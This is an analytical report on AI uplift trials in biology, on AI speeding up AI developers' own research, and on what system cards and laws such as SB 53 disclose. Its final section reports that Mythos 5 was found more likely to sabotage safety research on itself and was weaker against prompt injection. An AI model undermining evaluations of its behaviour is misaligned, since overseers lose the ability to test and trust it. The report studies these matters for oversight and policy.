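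Poor use of the models may also explain the gap, although Zhang and colleagues' novices gained a great deal despite using them poorly. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason may be who writes the questions. Benchmark questions come from experts, who include the relevant facts and use the right terms, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse on badly written requests than the 2026 models do.

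Tests of AI agents give some support to this account. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and gave agents the evidence available at the time, without pointing out what mattered. The agents had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which Reilly and colleagues had based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert can supply such a hint, and a beginner usually can't. (A laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one, so the scores may understate the agents' judgement.)

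OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks built on raw experimental data to bring testing closer to everyday laboratory work. Benchmarks that use charts and images from published papers may leave out the failed experiments and unclear images that researchers deal with every day.

Professional scientists have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. Inexperience therefore can't be the whole explanation.

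The evidence best fits a mixture of causes. Wrong advice, badly framed questions and the physical difficulty of the work all held the 2025 participants back. Better models can reduce the first two problems, but better text will help less with the physical work. How much each cause contributed is still unclear, because Rodriguez and colleagues' count covers one task and doesn't show how the control group would have done with the same correction. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes identified in their study, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

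Some researchers never accepted that hands-on skill was much of a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use examples of models' guidance to argue that the models can already lead motivated users through developing biological weapons. A person could follow good guidance and still fail, and the Active Site trial gives reason to doubt that they would succeed. But the trial doesn't settle the matter, since a determined person could spend much longer than 156 hours in the laboratory.

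### Novices or experts

Most of the trials test whether a model can help an untrained person. Critics think this is the wrong group to watch, because trained people get more out of a model and so will benefit first when models improve. By the time a trial finds large gains among beginners, models may have been helping trained people for a year or more. A developer that waits for such a trial before strengthening its safeguards would be acting late.

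The critics also point to past attackers. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attempted biological attacks in the 1990s, had science degrees, and US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a senior biodefence researcher. People like these usually lack some particular piece of knowledge or experience, which a model may be able to supply.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if able to. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, and 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. To lead to as many additional successful attacks by experts as by novices, a model would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's. If a novice's chance rose by more than 0.07 percentage points, novices would account for more of the additional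 successful attacks even if experts went from no chance of success to certainty. Experts also have less to learn from a model.

However, the calculation assumes that malicious intent is equally common in both groups and that every attack is equally harmful, although an expert might make something far worse. It also omits states, as well as groups that recruit experts. Most importantly, it divides everyone into novices and experts, although many people have a science degree or experience in a neighbouring field.

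Models may make the most difference for that middle group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in adjacent fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field mainly gain speed and breadth. In Anthropic's crop exercise, general microbiologists with a model roughly matched the specialists, which is consistent with this. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more than students, which fits the view that training helps people use a model, although the differences could be due to chance. There is also some evidence that models can hinder experts working outside their own speciality. In a small 2025 trial by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, trained biologists assessing an unfamiliar hazard did slightly worse with a model, partly because false answers misled them.

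There is reason to keep measuring uplift among beginners, because there are more of them, and to test trained people as well, because they may benefit sooner. A finding of little novice uplift can't give developers an early warning, since people who already have some of the skills could still gain a lot.

### Results that would change minds

Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would do more than any other study to settle the argument about beginners. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how the results of a repeat would change their estimates of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% before the forecasters learned the original trial's result and 0.2% afterward. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of people with models finished, against 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks.

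These changes are modest, partly because the forecasters were also counting accidents, such as laboratory leaks, which have little to do with whether chatbots help attackers. The forecasters also didn't expect such a dramatic result. Their median prediction was that 7% of the model group would finish in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly models improve on benchmarks, so these figures may be too low.

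If 5% of participants succeeded with the internet alone and 25% succeeded with a model, a trial of the same size would detect the difference about 95% of the time. People who think the internet is nearly as useful as a model would then have to give up that view, at least for beginners. To persuade people who think better advice will soon make beginners dangerous, a null result would need to come from a larger trial of current models, with participants who had learned to use them well. Their case would be much weaker if such a trial ruled out a gain of more than a few percentage points.

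Researchers would need a different design to study trained people. A new postdoctoral researcher and a professor with twenty years in virology differ much more in skill than two beginners do, so a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups. A crossover trial avoids this problem by comparing people with themselves. Each expert does one task with the model and a similar one without it, and half of them start with the model. The tasks must be equally hard, and what people learn in the first must not help them much in the second.

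If such a trial found that a model helped experienced researchers do harmless laboratory work much faster, or succeed at tasks just outside their field, novice trials would seem to give a late warning. If experts gained little while beginners gained a lot, the focus on novices would be justified. METR's post on the Active Site trial also urges researchers to start piloting expert studies now. It warns that expert teams are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define for inventing something new than for following an established method.

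## How far AI speeds up developers' own research

AI developers use their own models to do AI research. The help these models give researchers is uplift in the same sense as in the biology trials, and it raises concerns about pace even if nobody involved intends harm. If AI doubles the speed of progress, developers make as much progress during three months of safety testing as they used to make in six, and each new model can speed up work on the next. Outsiders may also fall further behind. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

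Some safety frameworks include a threshold for research speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the one in Anthropic's policy of July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if a plausible cause is AI automating research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

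To measure how much AI speeds up a company's research, researchers would ideally compare the company with itself over the same months, with the same staff and computers but no AI. Nobody can observe that, so they compare the company with its own past. But the company has since hired people and bought computers, which may also have sped up its research. Taking AI away from some randomly chosen employees would help only partly, because they would still use code, data and tools that AI had helped their colleagues make.

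### Programmers in a randomised trial

The best-known experiment on the subject took place outside the AI companies. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Each programmer did some tasks with AI and some without.

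Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

That result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, describes newer data suggesting that recent models speed programmers up materially. But METR no longer trusts this kind of trial to show by how much, because some programmers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, when they expected AI to make the work faster and didn't want to do it by hand. Suppose half of someone's tasks take three hours without AI and one hour with it, while the other half take three hours either way. If that person withholds the first half, the trial finds no effect, although AI has cut the total working time by a third.

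Many programmers also run several AI agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure of speed. Someone who used to finish a task in two hours may now run three tasks side by side and finish them all in three hours. Each task takes longer, but the programmer completes twice as much work per hour.

### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day as in the years before AI wrote much of it. Even if every line were as useful as before, research would not go eight times as fast, because researchers also have to think, read, talk to each other and wait for experiments. If coding takes up a share c of the work and becomes k times faster, and the rest stays the same, then

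overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ k)

If coding takes half the time in a project and becomes eight times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8), or about 1.8, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

The formula assumes that researchers need a fixed amount of code for each result, but the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic reports casts doubt on that. If coding was half the work and each result still needed the same amount of code, researchers could produce at most twice as much code, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. An eightfold increase means that they now write more code per result.

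Some of the extra code written with AI is probably worth writing. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues now try far more ideas, including some that once would not have seemed worth a day or two of programming. To account for the value of extra code, one can use a formula common in economics, in which more of one input partly makes up for less of another. If code and other work matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives a speed-up of about 2.8.

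Other lines of code add little. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten programmers who had tasks of both kinds wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI as without. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". But AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis, which both calculations have so far left out.

| If coding is half the work | Fixed amount of code per result | More code partly replaces other work |
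|---|---|---|
| Coding 8 times faster | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Coding 4 times faster | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Coding 8 times faster, the rest 2 times faster | 3.2 | 4.0 |

These figures describe the speed of researchers, and progress also depends on the computers that run their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety:

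software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Researchers who work 2.8 times as fast with the same computers would make software progress about 1.8 times as fast. They would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the original rate of progress.

Cotra thinks the requirement is higher still. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes that software progress must speed up two to three times and that labour and research computing matter equally, then squares the range to get a labour speed-up of about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that a doubling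 now requires a tenfold labour speed-up, with wide uncertainty.

### What staff believe

Companies can also ask their employees how much AI speeds them up, but the answers can be wrong. Programmers in the 2025 trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, when the true figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by roughly half. The forum post *wunan's shortform* cites that trial as a reason to doubt an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of a model reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3.

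By October 2026 the answers were much higher. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result, which came from emoji votes, as very loose evidence.

Correcting for an error as large as the one in 2025 would reduce 12 to 8, so overconfidence of that size can't fully account for the answer. It is less clear what the staff meant by their answer. Someone who uses AI to write a program in an hour instead of a day may answer "eight", but might never have bothered to write it without AI.

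Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter meaning of "four times", under which Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Greenblatt considered a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely for Claude Mythos. But Cotra notes that the later figure of 12 is surprisingly close to the tenfold speed-up that a doubling of progress might require. The match is mild support at best, since both numbers are so uncertain.

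### One claim, from February to November

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report judged the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this judgment, in large part because of the survey. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of, for example, twenty people, a single answer makes up 5% of the result.

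METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a large speed-up before AI can do the whole job. METR recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported since its release that it had automated any of those fields. This is better evidence than the survey, but some of it appeared only after the release, so Anthropic couldn't have used that part when deciding whether to release the model.

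By August, Anthropic's AI was writing a "large majority" of the code going into its products, and the company was less certain about the risks than before, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers needed to know how close Anthropic was to the threshold of two, but the public wording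 was as consistent with a speed-up of 1.2 as with the company's actual estimate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to be reached before the risk becomes high.

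On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

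The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated how much faster the scores had risen since October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
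| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't rule out a small speed-up. METR's confidence in a figure near two depends partly on evidence the public can't see.

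Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons with other companies' models misleading.

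Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the estimate of a twofold speed-up unsurprising. Anthropic had already estimated the speed-up in its system cards at 1.5 or more in late September and later at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. The internal models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same, which was arguable from the released models alone. The speed-up is also higher than some careful sceptics expected. Greenblatt, for example, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

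Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. In its filing to go public, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The difference may be due to the baseline. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR used the average over nineteen months, which included a relatively slow period. If the index rose by 10 points a year on average and by 13 in its fastest sustained period, a rise of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average rate but only about 1.5 times the fastest sustained rate.

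### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is twice as fast as before, that would mean AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

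Tadepalli objects that the estimate leaves out the computing power used for experiments, as opposed to training the finished models. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. In Greenblatt's equation, when labour and research computing grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the proportional gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% gives AI a share of 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

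This argument shows what would follow if Anthropic had expanded its research computing that much, but an incentive to do so doesn't prove that it did. How to divide the credit between AI and computing power is also partly a matter of definition, because if Anthropic bought computers to keep up with AI, AI would be an indirect cause of the purchase. The distinction matters more for policy, because if experiments need that much computing power, governments could slow the process by restricting computing power, as Tadepalli favours.

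METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This is consistent with the bottleneck formula, because the formula's ceiling on the speed-up rises as AI takes over more of the work besides coding. However, most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AI may be much less help in deciding which experiments are worth running, and running more experiments quickly can still produce nothing useful.

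### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

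Both statements can be true. Suppose good ideas have become harder to find, and without AI, Google's progress would have slowed to 70% of its old pace. If AI brought it back to 100%, progress would be no faster than in the past, but about 1.4 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind than the October report covered.

The settings also differed. Finding rapid acceleration in a safety report could bring a company closer to a threshold and its obligations, while making the same claim in an interview advertises the company's technology. A remark to a journalist is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but Google should now say whether the October finding still holds.

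### Measurements that would settle the matter

Evaluators could test whether Google and Anthropic really differ by scoring both companies' models, including unreleased ones, on the same index and with the same baseline years. They should date each model from the day most employees could use it, because that is when it can start to speed up research. If Anthropic's rate stayed near two for another year while Google's remained flat, the choice of baseline would be unlikely to explain the difference. If Anthropic's rate fell towards its old level, the past year would look more like a single jump.

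The index would need harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Once a model passes nearly everything in a test, its score hardly rises as it improves further.

A more direct measure of software progress is how much computing power a company needs to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If that requirement used to halve every eight months and now halves every four, software progress is twice as fast. Companies could publish this measure alongside the growth of their research computing and staff, setting each series to 100 in a base year to avoid revealing absolute amounts. Readers could then test Tadepalli's objection.

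A developer could also randomly assign whole projects to either its newest model or last year's for a month, and have graders who don't know which model was used judge the results. Because the company would choose the projects, nobody could withhold the tasks that AI helps with most. Results per project would also still be meaningful if people ran many agents at once.

If the newer model doubles the speed of research, assigning one project in ten to the older model would reduce the month's output by about 5%. A company might accept that, although it would need many projects or several rounds to get a precise answer. The result would show how much the newer model speeds up research compared with the older one, not the total effect of AI. METR has also begun to estimate time savings from records of what coding agents do. This method doesn't slow the company's work, but someone still has to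 guess how long each task would have taken without the agent.

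## What a system card should disclose, and what cards leave out

The public learns of most uplift trials and capability tests through system cards, so how much a reader can check depends on what developers choose or are required to include.

### From one page to two hundred

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a one- or two-page document in which developers would state what a model was for, how they had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. Many models at the time did a single job, such as detecting smiles in photographs, so a short document could cover them.

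A general-purpose chatbot has many uses and can go wrong in many ways. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long and dealt mostly with possible harms. It compared an early version of the model with the released one and described what more than 50 outside experts had found. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Developers still give both reasons for withholding information.

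Some cards now exceed 200 pages. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a section on use of the model inside the company. It also separates the tests OpenAI used to judge whether the model had reached a danger level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results that judgment rests on.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It places heavier duties on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

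Every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can contain little more than contact details and the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their safety framework. They can put all this in a system card.

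"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. The model must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. A company can therefore comply without disclosing how its chatbot responds to suicidal users.

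Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as is safe, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Large developers can also face this penalty for breaking their own safety framework or for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Precise claims in a card therefore carry more weight than before, but lawyers also have a reason to prefer vague ones, which are harder to prove false.

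New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amended text repeats California's rules on transparency reports and redactions almost word for word (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). It is a little stricter in requiring large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risk and in setting penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The original penalties were ten times as high (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

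The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties, and a voluntary code gives companies a recognised way to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

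That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a Model Report much more demanding than anything the American states ask for. The developer must justify why the risks are acceptable, state what would invalidate that justification, and describe how it decided to go ahead. It must supply all relevant test results, explain how it elicited them, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples.

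Under the European rules, the full report goes to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The public gets a summary with high-level descriptions, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The American rules instead give everybody a summary.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
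| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| What the public gets | Transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | The same | Summary of the Model Report, where necessary |
| What developers may withhold | Trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety | The same | From the public, sensitive commercial or safeguard details; from the regulator, only what national security law forbids them to share |
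| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The European fines reported in Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) are much larger. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that new models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

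The American laws also leave large gaps. They count a model as deployed only when someone outside the company can use it, so a model used only internally needs no public report. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Each large developer also explains in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Neither state requires developers to include in the summaries which version they tested, how hard they tried to elicit the model's abilities, or how many questions they asked.

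### Eleven things a reader needs

To check a safety claim, a reader needs a good deal more than these laws make public:

1. The exact version tested, which may differ from the one released.
2. Whether safeguards were on or off, because refusals lower the score.
3. The elicitation, including tools, number of attempts and computing budget.
4. The number of questions and the uncertainty. The card for Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. At a score of 80%, the margin of error on 33 questions is about 14 percentage points either way.
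5. How people did on the same test, and who they were. "Above the human average" could refer to students or to professors.
6. The threshold, who set it and when. A company that chooses a pass mark after seeing the score can always pass.
7. Tests that failed or that the developer dropped. If it ran twenty and reports twelve, readers should know that the other eight exist.
8. Contamination, which means that test questions got into the training data. In a test for dangerous knowledge this makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but in a test of good behaviour it makes the model look safer.
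9. Regressions, meaning every safety test on which the new model did worse than the last one. These belong in one place near the front.
10. Use inside the company before release: when it began, how many people had access and what monitoring was in place.
11. Who made the release decision and why, how long they had the results beforehand, who disagreed, and what result would have changed their minds.

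Two reporting standards from 2025 cover parts of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for chemical and biological question sets. A card gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For example, if a developer used all 48 questions in a test, its card gets the full point for stating that number. If the developer picked 48 of 100 questions, the card gets half a point for stating that it used 48, and the full point only if it also gives the original total and explains how the developer chose the questions.

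*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers the context in which a test was run. It scores reports from 0 to 2 on each of three principles (justifications, assumptions and limitations) and six features: who did the testing, what they tested, how, with what access and resources, with what conflicts of interest, and with what review. A report can get full marks for review even if nobody reviewed the work, as long as it discloses this and explains why. Both standards measure only the reporting, so a report on a dangerous model can get an excellent score.

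| What to disclose | In STREAM's checklist | In Audit Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | One criterion | Part of "what" |
| Safeguards on or off | One criterion | Part of "access" |
| Elicitation | One criterion | Part of "how" and "access" |
| Number of questions, uncertainty | Two criteria | Part of "how" |
| Human baseline | Three criteria | Part of "how" |
| Threshold | One criterion, with full marks only for score ranges and whether they were set in advance | Part of "justifications" |
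| Failed or dropped tests | No criterion | At most under "limitations" |
| Contamination | No criterion | At most under "limitations" |
| Regressions | No criterion | No heading |
| Internal use | No criterion | No heading |
| Release decision | Criteria on conclusions, time and disagreements | No heading |

A developer could therefore do very well on both standards without disclosing that its model had become worse at resisting attacks or that the developer had dropped eight tests. This is partly because both standards cover how tests are reported, while some of these items concern the company. The European Code does cover internal use, differences between versions and the release decision, but developers give that information to the regulator.

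Developers have done poorly even on the items the standards cover. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Usually, two of the three researchers scored each test separately before all three resolved disagreements, and they gave the companies a chance to object. The researchers had also helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports against their own idea of a good report, which the companies had not yet seen.

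For one test, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. Across the three reports, companies fully met 8 of 23 criteria at least once and partly met another 8. None met the remaining 7, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full and saying what result would have disproved the company's conclusion.

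Some omissions hid important findings. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that it had improved but not what level it had reached. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and was roughly level on the rest. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in a format with one right answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The test's makers later used their recommended format, in which a model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. They published that recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. But readers who saw the equal scores had no warning that results in the easier format might have stopped rising even as the models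 improved.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports that developers and outside testers published between 2023 and early 2025. The average score was 0.86 out of 2. It was 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for conflicts of interest, including how the testers were chosen and paid. Seventeen reports contained no information on conflicts of interest. Google's four reports ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that company policy doesn't explain all the gaps. The people who write one report may not know what colleagues put in another.

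### "The model does not reach the threshold"

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can give expert advice on laboratory problems, and writes in the system card that the model "does not reach the threshold." A reader can only decide whether to believe this statement.

Now suppose the developer adds that the model scored 54% and that the threshold is 60%. Readers still need to know how many questions there were to judge whether the model is clearly below the threshold. If it got 27 of 50 right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, so its true ability could be anywhere from 40% to 68%. If it got 270 of 500 right, the margin is about 4 points, and the result is safely below the threshold.

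The developer may also have counted refusals as wrong answers. If the model refused 6 of the 50 questions, it got 27 of the other 44 right, which is 61% and over the threshold. A reader would need to know whether the safeguards were on, whether the model had web search, and whether it got more than one attempt.

The card should also explain why the threshold is 60%. If undergraduates average 60% on this test, a model that scores less probably isn't an expert adviser, and the test can rule out the danger. If the developer instead used the experts' average of 90%, a model that scored 85% would also "not reach the threshold", although it would know far more than a beginner.

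A version that a reader could check might look like this:

> We tested the 3 October snapshot in a helpful-only version with all classifiers off. It had web search and ten attempts per question, and we scored its most frequent answer. It got 270 of 500 questions right (54%, 95% interval 50% to 58%) and refused none. Sixty biology undergraduates averaged 60% on the same questions. Before testing, we registered with an outside institute that a score below 60% would count as strong evidence that the model lacks this ability. We ran two other tests of the same ability, and the model scored below our cutoff on one and above it on the other. Our head of safety judged that the model does not reach the threshold, because the test where it scored above the cutoff allows guessing. One of four internal reviewers disagreed.

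This version is about 120 words long and contains nothing that would help an attacker. It also includes a failed test and a reviewer's dissent, both of which the original sentence left out. The conclusion may still be right, but readers can now dispute the reason given for it. They still have to trust that the developer counted correctly and listed every test, because only someone with access to the records can confirm that.

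Real thresholds are often harder to check than this one. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons, for example, have no pass mark. In such cases, it helps most if the developer also says what evidence would have led it to the opposite conclusion. If it can't name any, it has not really tested the claim. If a developer instead assumes that its model has reached the threshold, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1 with its lower biological weapons threshold, the score matters less and readers have more reason to ask about the safeguards.

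### Bad news under reassuring headlines

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with recent cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers examined only the documents and did not examine the models.

They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results. Some depend on the company's own testing software or unpublished methods, some on very large computing budgets, and some on settings that customers can't use. OpenAI and Google do much the same. For tests of general ability, the main danger is that customers pay for performance they won't get. Reproducibility matters more for safety tests, because if outsiders can't repeat a developer's low score on a dangerous task, they can't find out whether better elicitation would have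 raised it.

Simula's more serious objection is that Anthropic disclosed regressions in the card quietly, under a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found in tests that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and at handling risks of self-harm. The researchers call Anthropic's presentation of these results the clearest case of making the model look better than the evidence supports.

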